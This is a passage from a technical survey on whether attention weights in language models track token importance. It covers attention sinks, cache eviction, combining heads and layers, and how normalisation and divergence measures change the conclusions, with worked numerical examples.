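The measure also complicates the view that sinks have negligible values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 14%. (The paper gives identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a copying error.) Yet when Cunningham and Cirone scaled the sink's value down towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. They found that the sink's value tends to point away from the other tokens' values, and they argue that it cancels the combined effect of many small weights on unimportant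 tokens. Perplexity may also have risen because the first token can attend only to itself, so zeroing its value removes everything attention adds to its own vector, from which later layers compute its key.

### When the largest weights are good enough

The three-item example also gives one reason to favour attention weights. Removing A alone changes the output least, but a head that can keep only one item should keep A. Keeping only A moves the output from (2.2, 2.0) to (2, 2), a distance of 0.2, whereas keeping only B or only C moves it by more than 3. Removing B and C together changes the output less than removing either alone, because their effects cancel.

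For any set of items removed together, with a total weight of P, the change after renormalising has the length

P · ‖average of the removed values − average of the kept values‖

where both averages use the attention weights. Keeping the items with the largest weights makes P as small as possible. It may not give the smallest distance between the averages, so another set can still do better.

Shi and Gu (2026), in *Trust the Mass*, compared keeping the tokens with the largest attention weights with keeping the best sets of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens they could find. They tested 220,656 combinations of head and query from eight models. Keeping the largest weights was close to optimal, and the best sets they found closed a median of only 2% to 5% of the gap it left to the full output. Their search covered only a shortlist of tokens with large weights or large individual effects, but a wider search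 on a sample still put the median below 12% for the four main model families. Better sets existed in some cases, mainly where many tokens outside the kept set shared a substantial part of the attention.

This result is consistent with the removal formula. Shi and Gu compared sets of tokens, and a set can be nearly the best one even if the weights inside it rank the items badly. "Near-optimal" also means close to the best set of that size, and even the best set may give an output far from the full one. The rule also keeps sinks, which makes sense when the remaining weights must be renormalised.

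The finding covers one head and a query whose weights are already known. Cache eviction has to choose which tokens to keep before later queries arrive, and Shi and Gu attribute most of the extra error in existing methods to not knowing those queries. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* is consistent with this explanation. With room for 128 tokens, Mistral-7B's average score on a set of long-text tasks rose from 35.87 to 39.81 when queries from a trial continuation of the text replaced queries from the prompt. Scoring tokens by the removal formula added only a minor improvement.

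However, value vectors help some eviction methods. Goel and colleagues report gains of more than 30% from adding the removal formula to H2O, a method that adds up past attention. In *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed only the ranking rule in another method so that it took values into account. This improved results in 72.6% of the settings where attention-based selection had done worse than the full cache, but in only 32.4% of the others. Values may therefore be most useful when the available weights poorly predict those that later queries will produce.

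### What the one-head formulas leave out

Both removal formulas describe a change in one head's output, which still has to pass through the rest of the model. It first passes through the head's output matrix, or output projection, which can stretch some directions, shrink others, and in the extreme case map a large change to zero. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, point out that a token can rank highly within its head and still contribute very little to the layer after this step. Changes in different heads can also reinforce or cancel one another in the layer's total.

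The layer adds the attention output to the residual stream, the running vector that each position carries from layer to layer. Removing an item may therefore change the attention output a lot but this vector only a little. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of a position's result comes from other positions and how much from its own vector. In models such as BERT, the share from other positions was well below one half, whereas earlier analyses had assumed an equal split.

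Later layers then compute new queries, keys and values from the changed vectors, so attention in those layers can change too. The one-head formulas leave out these changes because they hold the queries, keys and values fixed. In *ACCT*, Liu, Tian and Wang (2026) train a system to predict which tokens have a large removal effect. They state that their score measures a local change, not the loss from rerunning the whole model without the token.

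Earlier layers create a different problem by changing what an attention weight refers to. After the first layer, the vector at a position contains information from other positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much of each vector in BERT came from the token originally at that position, and the median after one layer was 30.6%. The original token was still the largest single contributor through the first three layers, but after that other tokens sometimes contributed more.

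A weight on the seventh position in a late layer is therefore a weight on a mixture, only part of which comes from the seventh token. Changing the model's design could reduce this problem. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) found that deep layers, unlike shallow ones, benefit from values computed directly from the original token. Each value in such a layer would come from a single token, although the keys used to compute the weights would still carry context.

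In an ordinary transformer, a head in a late layer can give no weight to a word's position and still depend on the word, if an earlier layer has copied the word's content to a position the head does attend to.

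## Combining many heads and layers into one attention score

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each token in its input receives 1,024 attention weights for every token the model writes. Researchers have to reduce these to one attention score per item, and the rule they choose can determine whether attention appears to agree with importance scores.

### Fixed rules

Most studies combine heads and layers using a rule that needs no training and is the same for every model. Each rule rests on an assumption about how attention relates to importance.

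| Rule | An item's attention score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average weight over all heads and layers | Every head is equally informative |
| Last layer | Average weight over the heads of the final layer | A position in the final layer still represents its original token |
| Maximum | Largest weight from any head | Heads attend strongly only to items that matter |
| Attention rollout | Weights multiplied along every path through the layers, then added up | Information moves between positions in proportion to the weights |
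| Retrieval heads | Average weight over a few heads that copy text from the input | The model uses the input mainly by copying from it |

The last-layer assumption is doubtful because each vector already mixes information from many tokens by that layer. Taking the maximum across heads is vulnerable to attention sinks, since one head with a large weight on a sink token is enough to rank that token first.

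Cohen-Wang and colleagues show why researchers pick out particular heads. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head in layer 19 put large weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the model's response. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. A head that finds figures may be a poor guide to importance when the model summarises a whole article.

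The rule must also combine the tokens within an item. Adding up their weights favours long items, while averaging can hide a few important words in a long passage. For example, a 100-token passage with a weight of 0.02 on three tokens and zero on the rest has an average of 0.0006, so it ranks below a passage of the same length with 0.001 on every token. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces harmful outputs back to text planted in a model's input, reports that a baseline that averages over an item's tokens performs poorly.

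Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, compared the maximum, mean and minimum over heads. Their method takes the largest weight from any head in each layer and multiplies the results across layers, so an item scores well only if it consistently receives strong attention. They set a minimum value in each layer so that one weak layer cannot wipe out the score. They tested how well the scores picked out the answer within a text, using 350 questions and Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the maximum scored 0.601, the mean 0.570 and the minimum 0.443. The maximum's lead over the mean is about the same size as the ±0.03 margin of error on the top score. Finding the answer is also closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

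### How averaging can hide a useful head

In this invented example, a model has two heads and four items. An item's importance is the drop in the log-probability of the model's response when that item is removed.

| Item | Importance | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
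| D | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Rank correlation with importance | | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Head 1 ranks the items perfectly, but the mean of the two heads has a correlation of −0.4 with importance and ranks the useless item D first. Both heads have the same total weight, but head 2 concentrates its weight on one item, so it affects the averaged ranking more than head 1, which spreads its weight more evenly. Taking the maximum instead of the mean does little better.

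Averaging can also help. If many heads track importance roughly and make different errors, the errors partly cancel. This may be why, for some models in the earlier work that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, plain averaging came close to methods that ablate every example.

### Attention rollout

Averaging over layers ignores the way information moves from one position to another between layers. Attention rollout tries to follow it. Let A⁽ˡ⁾ be the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over heads, with one row for each query. A common version mixes this table with the identity matrix I, which stands for the vector that each position carries forward in the residual stream, and then multiplies the layers together:

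Â⁽ˡ⁾ = ½A⁽ˡ⁾ + ½I

R = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ Â⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ Â⁽¹⁾

The entry in row i and column j of R estimates how much of token j has reached position i after L layers.

Suppose a model has two layers and reads three tokens from left to right. In layer 1, position 2 gives a weight of 0.8 to token 1 and 0.2 to itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 gives 0.1 to position 1 and 0.9 to position 2. The scores for position 3 depend on the rule:

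| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Mean of both layers | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rollout without the identity matrix | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Rollout with the identity matrix | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the raw weights gives token 1 most of the credit, because most of the content at position 2 already came from token 1 when position 3 attended to it. Including the residual stream puts token 2 slightly ahead again. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that attention and the residual stream contribute equally, and in BERT the measured share from other positions is well below one half.

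Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that rollout assumes tokens combine linearly, based only on the attention weights. Lan and colleagues add that rollout becomes diffuse in deep models because it sums a huge number of weak paths.

In left-to-right models, the first token can also attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it in the multiplication stays there. If every later position gave half of its attention to the first token, mixing with the identity matrix would halve that, and each layer would move a quarter of the remaining share to the first token. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together would have about 0.01% of the total.

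Lan and colleagues found that rollout did only slightly better than random scores at locating answers with Llama-3.1-8B (0.147 against 0.113). They also measured how much more the model's text changed when they masked the highest-scoring tokens than when they masked the lowest-scoring ones. The difference was 0.082 for rollout and 0.323 for AttnLRP. In an older comparison on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Neely and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.05 to 0.27 between rollout and five other attribution methods. Most of those methods also agreed little with one another, so the low correlations are weak evidence against rollout in particular.

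Rollout has done much better on tasks that combine images and text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight methods by restoring the input in order of importance and measuring how quickly the output recovered. On VisualPuzzles, a set of visual reasoning problems, rollout scored 0.622, ahead of the paper's own method at 0.617. Rollout came second when the test deleted input instead. Its failure on one language model therefore doesn't show that it fails everywhere, but the reason for the contrast is unclear because the studies differ in their models, tasks and tests.

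### Learning a coefficient for each head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues let data decide how much to rely on each head. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), starts by giving every item one feature per head. For item s, response Y and head k,

xₖ(s) = (1/|Y|) Σⱼ Σᵢ aₖ(i, j)

where j runs over the tokens of the response, i runs over the tokens of the item, and aₖ(i, j) is the weight that head k gives to token i when the model generates token j. The attention score is a weighted sum of these features:

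w(s) = Σₖ θₖxₖ(s)

Each head has one coefficient θₖ, which is the same for all items and examples. Training starts with every coefficient set to the same positive value, which gives the same ranking as plain averaging.

The training target comes from random ablations. For each training example, the researchers repeatedly remove a random half of the items on average, by preventing every head from attending to them. They then record the probability p that the model assigns to its original response. Let vₛ be 1 if item s is still present and 0 if it is gone. AT2 predicts the result by adding up the scores of the remaining items:

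f̂(v) = Σₛ vₛw(s)

Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the linear correlation between this prediction and log(p/(1 − p)). This transformation stretches the range of probabilities to better suit a linear prediction. Linear correlation ignores the overall scale of the predictions, so training determines how much to rely on each head relative to the others, not the absolute size of an effect.

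This target differs from leave-one-out scores because about half of the other items are also missing. In the earlier example of two duplicate passages, either of which is enough for a correct answer, each passage has a leave-one-out score of zero. A linear fit to all four combinations gives each passage ½, the same as its Shapley value.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took 64,000 runs of the model. Once AT2 has learned its coefficients, it needs no ablations for a new example. A method that ablates every new example 32 times also reaches 64,000 runs after 2,000 examples. Many efficient implementations of attention don't store the weights, so the relevant ones have to be recomputed, which took less than half as long as one run of the model.

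### How AT2 compares with averaging and repeated ablation

The researchers tested three models on 400 examples from each dataset. For two of the models, the items came from a document in the prompt. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the items also included the text the model wrote before its final response.

| Model | Test datasets | General training dataset | Heads with large coefficients |
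|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, Natural Questions | Dolly 15k | Spread across layers |
| Phi-3.5-mini | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, MS MARCO, Natural Questions | Dolly 15k | Mostly in middle layers |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | DROP, Global Opinions QA | AGIEval | Spread across layers |

The evaluation of AT2 used two measures. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results of random ablations. The top-k drop is the fall in log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring items, with k set to five in this study. AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and gradients. It performed about as well as a linear model fitted separately to many ablations of each test example. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly.

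The separately fitted model is a strong baseline. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested one such method, ContextCite. With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's linear datamodeling score was 0.83 on MS MARCO and 0.89 on Natural Questions. With Qwen 3 8B, the scores were 0.84 and 0.94. These scores come from a different set-up and don't measure AT2, but they show that a simple sum of item scores can predict the effects of ablation well.

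AT2 also performed similarly whether it trained on the test task or on a general dataset, and coefficients learned from single tokens worked for whole sentences. It is therefore unlikely that the method had merely fitted features of one dataset. But each model needs its own coefficients, and the difference between Phi-3.5-mini and the other two suggests that no fixed choice of layers would suit all three.

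AT2 cannot represent interactions between items because it adds up their scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention helps produce the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one the model chooses. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both. The weights can then highlight evidence for "dog" even though the response says "cat".

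### Choosing heads after seeing the scores

Fitting or selecting heads can produce apparent agreement even when attention is unrelated to importance. Suppose a researcher compares 1,024 heads with the importance scores of 20 items, and every head ranks the items at random. Each head's expected rank correlation with the scores is zero, but if the heads are independent, the highest correlation will average about 0.68. Reporting that head as evidence that attention tracks importance would be a mistake, because its expected correlation on a new example is still zero.

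Using more examples reduces this inflation. If the researcher has to choose one head for 100 such examples, the best average correlation will be only about 0.07. Real heads resemble one another, which leaves fewer independent chances to find a good match and so reduces the inflation, but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who publishes the most convincing of dozens of heat maps makes the same kind of selection by eye.

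Researchers can avoid this by choosing heads on one set of examples and measuring agreement on another. The split should keep each example whole, because sentences from the same document and response are not independent. Every other choice that depends on the results, such as the layer and the rule for combining tokens, should also be made on the first set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained on one part of each dataset and tested on another, and they trained their general version on a different dataset.

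The same problem can arise when researchers choose among generation steps. For each question, Lan and colleagues scored a method at the step where it located the answer best. Their score of 0.601 therefore depends on steps that a user could not identify without already knowing the answer. They also compared the maximum and the mean on the same 350 questions they used for the main result. Their masking test is less prone to this problem because it used scores averaged over all steps. On that test, their method was close to AttnLRP (0.315 against 0.323).

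If agreement holds on new examples, some heads carry information about which items influence the response, but that doesn't make an ordinary heat map faithful. A heat map of the plain average gives every head the same coefficient. For Phi-3.5-mini, that average was a poor guide to influence, even though AT2 could extract a good one from the same weights. A heat map of AT2's scores would have better support, but only as a prediction of what happens when items are removed. It wouldn't show that the heads with large coefficients caused the response, since a head can attend to an important word that affects the response through other heads.

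### Whether average attention identifies the heads that matter

Researchers can test a head's role by changing its attention weights and measuring the effect. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) did this for translations that depend on earlier sentences. For example, English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. They gave each model a correct translation and versions with one wrong word, and counted how often the model assigned the correct version the highest probability.

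They then forced one head at a time to put 99% of one word's attention on another, such as the pronoun's attention on the noun, and measured the change in accuracy. They considered ten such relations between words, so EuroLLM 1.7B, a translation-capable model with 384 heads, had 3,840 combinations of head and relation to test.

The researchers compared two predictors of these changes. Average attention is how much weight the head already gives to the relation. The accumulated gradient estimates how much a small increase in that weight would reduce the model's errors, averaged over the dataset. Their preferred error measure counts only examples where the model preferred a wrong word:

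L = max(0, p(wrong word) − p(correct word))

The table gives rank correlations between each predictor and the change in accuracy. The last two columns include only combinations where the intervention improved accuracy.

| Model and test | Attention, all | Gradient, all | Attention, improved | Gradient, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German, five earlier sentences | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.14 | 0.53 |
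| EuroLLM 1.7B, German, one earlier sentence | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German | 0.08 | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French | −0.02 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.36 |

Gradients were the better predictor in three of the four settings, and the two predictors were about equal in the fourth. Among the combinations that improved accuracy, gradients did much better in every setting. Nobody could identify those combinations in advance, so these results overstate how useful gradients are for prediction. But ranking all combinations by gradient still placed the most helpful ones near the top, and testing only the top 3% saved more than 96% of the computation.

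The comparison favours gradients in two ways. Unlike average attention, gradients use the correct translation. Also, a head that already gives most of its attention to a relation has little room to increase it, which may explain the negative correlations. Gradients were unreliable for single examples, where they could change sign as the researchers varied the attention weight, but averaging over the dataset made them more stable.

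Maka and colleagues also tested whether heads that attend strongly to the relevant relation already contribute as much to accuracy as they can. If so, reducing their attention should lower accuracy. In two such heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, they varied attention to that relation from 1% to 99%, but accuracy did not change significantly in either direction. They suggest that other heads attending to the same relation make these heads redundant.

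This experiment ranks heads, not input items, so it doesn't measure how well a heat map identifies important words. But it shows why a large coefficient in AT2 is not evidence that the model depends on that head. A redundant head's weights could be very good predictors of which words matter, even if the model would translate just as well without that head attending to them.

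## Normalisation and divergence between distributions

Attention scores from plain averaging are shares of a fixed total, but removal effects can be negative and add up to any number. A divergence measures how far apart two lists of shares are, so researchers must turn the removal effects into shares before using one.

### Converting removal effects into shares

The table shows the leave-one-out scores from the five-item example in the first section after each of four common conversions. Each column sums to one, apart from rounding.

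| Item | Leave-one-out score | Clipped at zero | Absolute value | Min-max scaled | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attention sink) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

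Clipping replaces every negative effect with zero and divides the rest by their total. Item 5, which misleads the model, then looks the same as an item with no effect. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) clip importance maps this way before comparing them with records of where people looked. They describe this as a deliberate restriction, because gaze has no negative values to compare with evidence against a prediction. Losing this distinction is more serious when the scores are utilities, because a researcher may want to know which items harm the answer.

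Clipping can also make noise count as importance. Suppose 100 irrelevant items have measured effects of 0.01 or −0.01, half of each. These errors cancel when the raw scores are summed, but clipping keeps only the positive ones, which add up to 0.5. If the one important item has an effect of 1.5, the irrelevant items make up a quarter of the total. If no item has a positive effect, the clipped scores sum to zero and can't be normalised.

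Taking absolute values keeps the size of each effect and discards its direction. That suits a comparison about influence, because an attention weight doesn't indicate direction either. Jain and Wallace had no negative scores because they used the absolute value of the gradient and the total variation distance between outputs. Absolute values are a poor choice for a comparison about utility, since item 5 gets three times the share of item 2, although item 2 helps the model and item 5 harms it.

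Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so the scores run from 0 to 1. Dividing by the total afterwards cancels the division by the range, so the only lasting change is the subtraction, which discards the zero point. The sink has almost no effect on the answer, but it gets 10% of the total because its score is well above that of item 5. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, point out that multiplying all scores by a constant preserves their ratios, while adding a constant does not. They added 5% or 10% of the largest score to every pixel of an importance map. Standard tests that use only the order of the pixels gave the same result as before, but a divergence would change.

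The softmax conversion is the same function that produces attention weights, with a temperature T:

qᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

where uᵢ is the importance score. It preserves the order of all the items, including the harmful ones, but it also loses the zero point, since adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The temperature sets how sharply the shares concentrate on the top item. In the table, halving it raises item 3 from 0.51 to 0.80. *Aligning Dense Retrievers with LLM Utility via Distillation* (2026) uses this conversion to train a search system on how useful each text is to a language model. A developer in that position can keep whichever temperature gives the best search results. Someone measuring agreement has no such guide, and can make the divergence larger or smaller by changing T.

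Applying softmax to attention weights a second time flattens them severely. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) does this to head-averaged attention before training it to match human-marked evidence. Because the weights lie between 0 and 1, no token can end up with more than e (about 2.7) times the share of another. If one token out of 100 had all the attention, the second softmax would leave it with 2.7%. A divergence computed from the flattened weights is therefore a poor measure of how the model distributed its attention.

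### Leaving items out

Researchers often want to compare only some of the items, such as the sentences of a document but not the instructions around it. They drop the attention weights of the other items and divide the remaining weights by their sum. If the dropped items held a share α of the attention, each remaining weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − α). This preserves the ratios among the remaining weights but loses their original total, so a document that received 40% of the model's attention can look identical to one that received 4%.

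Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, prove that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the full list and the renormalised one depends only on α:

JSD = ln 2 + ((1 − α)/2) ln(1 − α) − ((2 − α)/2) ln(2 − α)

The formula held to within rounding error on about 270,000 rows of attention weights from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. In the five-item example, dropping the sink removes 0.60 of the attention and produces a divergence of 0.27 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), about 40% of the maximum of 0.69.

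The result also depends on whether the heads are averaged before or after the sink is removed and the weights renormalised. Suppose one head gives 0.98 to a sink, 0.02 to item A and nothing to item B, while another gives 0.20 to the sink, 0.20 to A and 0.60 to B. Averaging first gives A 0.27 and B 0.73. Removing the sink and renormalising within each head first gives A 0.625 and B 0.375, because the first head's weight on A rises from 0.02 to 1. Heads that attend almost entirely to a sink may be doing very little, so renormalising each head separately can give their small remaining weights too much influence on the average.

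Excluding sinks requires a rule for recognising them. Many studies drop the first token or all special tokens. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), for example, compares attention with people's reading times after leaving out the markers that a model adds to its input. A fixed list of tokens can miss sinks elsewhere. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examines models that refine a whole text in repeated steps and shows a sink that moves between steps. It therefore counts a token as a sink in a given head and step if the average attention it receives exceeds the average for the other tokens by at least a set threshold.

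A threshold on attention alone can also remove items that matter. In the five-item example, a threshold of 0.3 correctly removes the sink, which exceeds the average of the others by 0.5. But if the researcher applies the rule again to the renormalised list, it removes item 3, the most important item. Su and colleagues stress that a token with high attention is a sink only if it also carries little information. Judging that from the importance scores would be circular, because dropping every item with high attention and low importance removes cases where the two lists disagree. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the rule beforehand, basing it on the token's type, position or value vector, and reporting the result with and without the excluded items.

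Some evidence suggests that sinks can hide a useful signal in the other attention weights, and that correcting for them recovers it. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision, a model that reads images and text, on finding the right image among several. In one difficult setting, choosing the image with the most raw attention was right 42.4% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.6% of the time, because sinks at the boundary positions distorted the attention. Choosing by corrected attention was more accurate than the model's answers in every setting. However, the test measured accuracy, not agreement with removal effects.

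### Items of different lengths

Removing a passage removes all of its tokens, so it is natural to compare the removal effect with the total attention on those tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise sum the size of the gradient over a source's tokens in their gradient baseline. Researchers who average attention per token should also divide the removal effect by the number of tokens.

Mixing the two can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a 150-token passage and a 50-token passage receive the same attention per token, and removing them lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

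| Comparison | Attention, long passage | Importance, long passage |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for both | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Averages per token for both | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average attention, total importance | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Attention gives the long passage too much weight in both consistent comparisons but seems to give it too little in the mixed one. Using totals also changes the reference for "no preference", because a model that attends equally to every token then gives each passage a share proportional to its length, not an equal share.

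### Three divergences and how they treat zeros

For two lists of shares, p and q, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two lists are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation distance were both introduced earlier for comparing model outputs. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two lists' KL divergences from their midpoint. Total variation distance is the share that would have to move between items to turn one list into the other.

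These measures differ most when an item has a positive share in one list and zero in the other.

| Measure | What an item with shares s and 0 adds | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | Infinity if the zero is in q; nothing if it is in p | None |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ s ln 2, or about 0.35s | ln 2, or about 0.69 nats |
| Total variation distance | ½ s | 1 |

The maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for lists of any length, as Jain and Wallace note. It is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms, so a reported value is hard to interpret without the base.

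Clipping often leaves importance scores of exactly zero, but softmax attention weights are never exactly zero. A single zero score therefore makes KL(attention‖importance) infinite, however well the other items match. *IHDec* gives the same problem as a reason to avoid KL when comparing a model's outputs before and after an ablation. The usual fix is to replace each zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends on that number. In the five-item example without the sink, KL(attention‖importance) is 3.61 if item 5 gets a share of 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.79 if it gets 10⁻³.

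Reversing the direction to KL(importance‖attention) avoids the infinity because it ignores the clipped items. The score then depends mainly on whether the important items receive enough attention, but it still includes small differences among items that hardly matter. *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025) trained a search system to match another model's attention over patches of a page, and KL worked worse than matching only the top patches or using cosine similarity. The paper attributes this to effort spent fitting irrelevant patches. This result concerns training, but the same patches would also add to a KL score used for measurement.

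### The five-item example

The next table compares the clipped importance scores with the attention scores and with a uniform list, which gives every item the same share. It shows KL divergence in the direction that stays finite.

| Items and list compared with importance | Jensen-Shannon (nats) | Total variation | KL(importance‖list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, attention | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.09 |
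| All five, uniform | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Without the sink, attention | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Without the sink, uniform | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With the sink included, attention is further from the importance scores than a uniform list, which treats all items as equal. Attention's Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.30 therefore indicates poor agreement, even though it is less than half the maximum. Removing the sink, a single token, makes attention much closer than the uniform list on all three measures.

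About 80% of the remaining 0.08 comes from item 5, which has 17.5% of the attention and a clipped importance of zero. Taking absolute values instead of clipping lowers the divergence without the sink to 0.01, but only because it counts harm to the correct answer as importance.

With the sink included, the other conversions also change the divergence, to 0.26 with absolute values, 0.19 with min-max scaling and 0.14 with a softmax at a temperature of 1. The softmax gives the lowest value largely because it flattens the target, and a flat target is closer to almost any list. That includes a uniform list, so researchers need to recompute the uniform list's divergence for every conversion.

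### Sharpness without ranking

A divergence can be large when two lists rank the items identically. Take three items with importance shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and two possible lists of attention scores:

| Attention scores | Order of the items | Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | Same as importance | 0.15 |
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 | Reversed | 0.02 |

The list with the right order has the higher divergence because it is much more concentrated than the importance scores. The reversed list is almost as flat as the scores, so little of its weight is misplaced. The correctly ordered list still identifies the most important item, which the reversed list gets wrong, but the reversed list is closer to how importance is divided among the items.

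Researchers can report order and sharpness separately. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses rank correlation to measure how well a model's attention matches people's gaze, and entropy to measure how widely the attention spreads. Entropy is −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and dividing it by its maximum gives 1 for uniform attention and 0 when all attention is on one item. Raising e to the power of the original entropy gives an effective number of items. In the five-item example without the sink, attention spreads over about 3.3 effective items and clipped importance over about 2.0, so some of the divergence reflects flatter attention.

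### Two measures on the same models

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, by Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), is an early study that reported both a divergence and a correlation. They used LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, with one attention layer on top. Such a network tends to compute very similar vectors for different words, so shuffling the attention weights often barely changes the output. They trained a version with more varied vectors, expecting its attention to be more meaningful, and compared both versions' attention with gradients normalised into shares.

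On average across the datasets, linear correlation rose by 64.84% and Jensen-Shannon divergence fell by 17.18% relative to the ordinary network. The table shows five of the 14 datasets.

| Dataset | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, varied | Divergence, ordinary | Divergence, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 2 (questions needing two facts) | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Quora (matching questions) | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
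| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tweets (drug side effects) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

For tweets, agreement improved when measured by correlation but worsened when measured by divergence. The reverse happened for SNLI, though the changes were small. Differences in sharpness could explain this pattern, since stretching or shifting all the scores in one list doesn't change the linear correlation, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

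A relative change depends heavily on the starting value, so the gap between 65% and 17% doesn't mean that correlation detected four times as much improvement. The correlation for bAbI 2 more than quadrupled because it started near zero, and without bAbI 2 and Quora the average rise would be only about a third. The direction of change on most datasets is better evidence that varied vectors helped, and the two measures largely agree on that direction.

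### Comparisons with human gaze

Gaze researchers have studied for longer how the choice of measure affects conclusions. Gaze shows where people looked, so agreement with it can help assess plausibility but not faithfulness, though the calculations are the same. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight measures for models that predict where people look in images. The measures ranked the models differently, partly because they treat missed regions and false highlights differently and are designed for different kinds of input. The researchers recommend KL for models that output probabilities, and linear correlation or a similar score for those that don't.

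The way a model's predictions are converted into a map can affect the KL score more than the choice of model does. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) converted each model's predictions into several maps, each suited to particular measures. With one kind of map, SalGAN narrowly beat DeepGaze II on KL, 0.483 to 0.489 (lower is better). With maps made for KL and correlation, DeepGaze II beat SalGAN, 0.386 to 0.463. DeepGaze II's own KL score ranged from 0.39 to 1.13 depending on the map.

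A more recent comparison shows the same sensitivity. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded where ten people looked in 33 scenes and asked several AI models to predict it. Gemini Pro matched the human gaze best on three of four measures, but GPT-4o was closest by KL. The models' maps came from their written answers, not their attention weights. The researchers blurred GPT-4o's points twice as widely as the human ones, and blurring fills in the near-zero regions to which KL is most sensitive.

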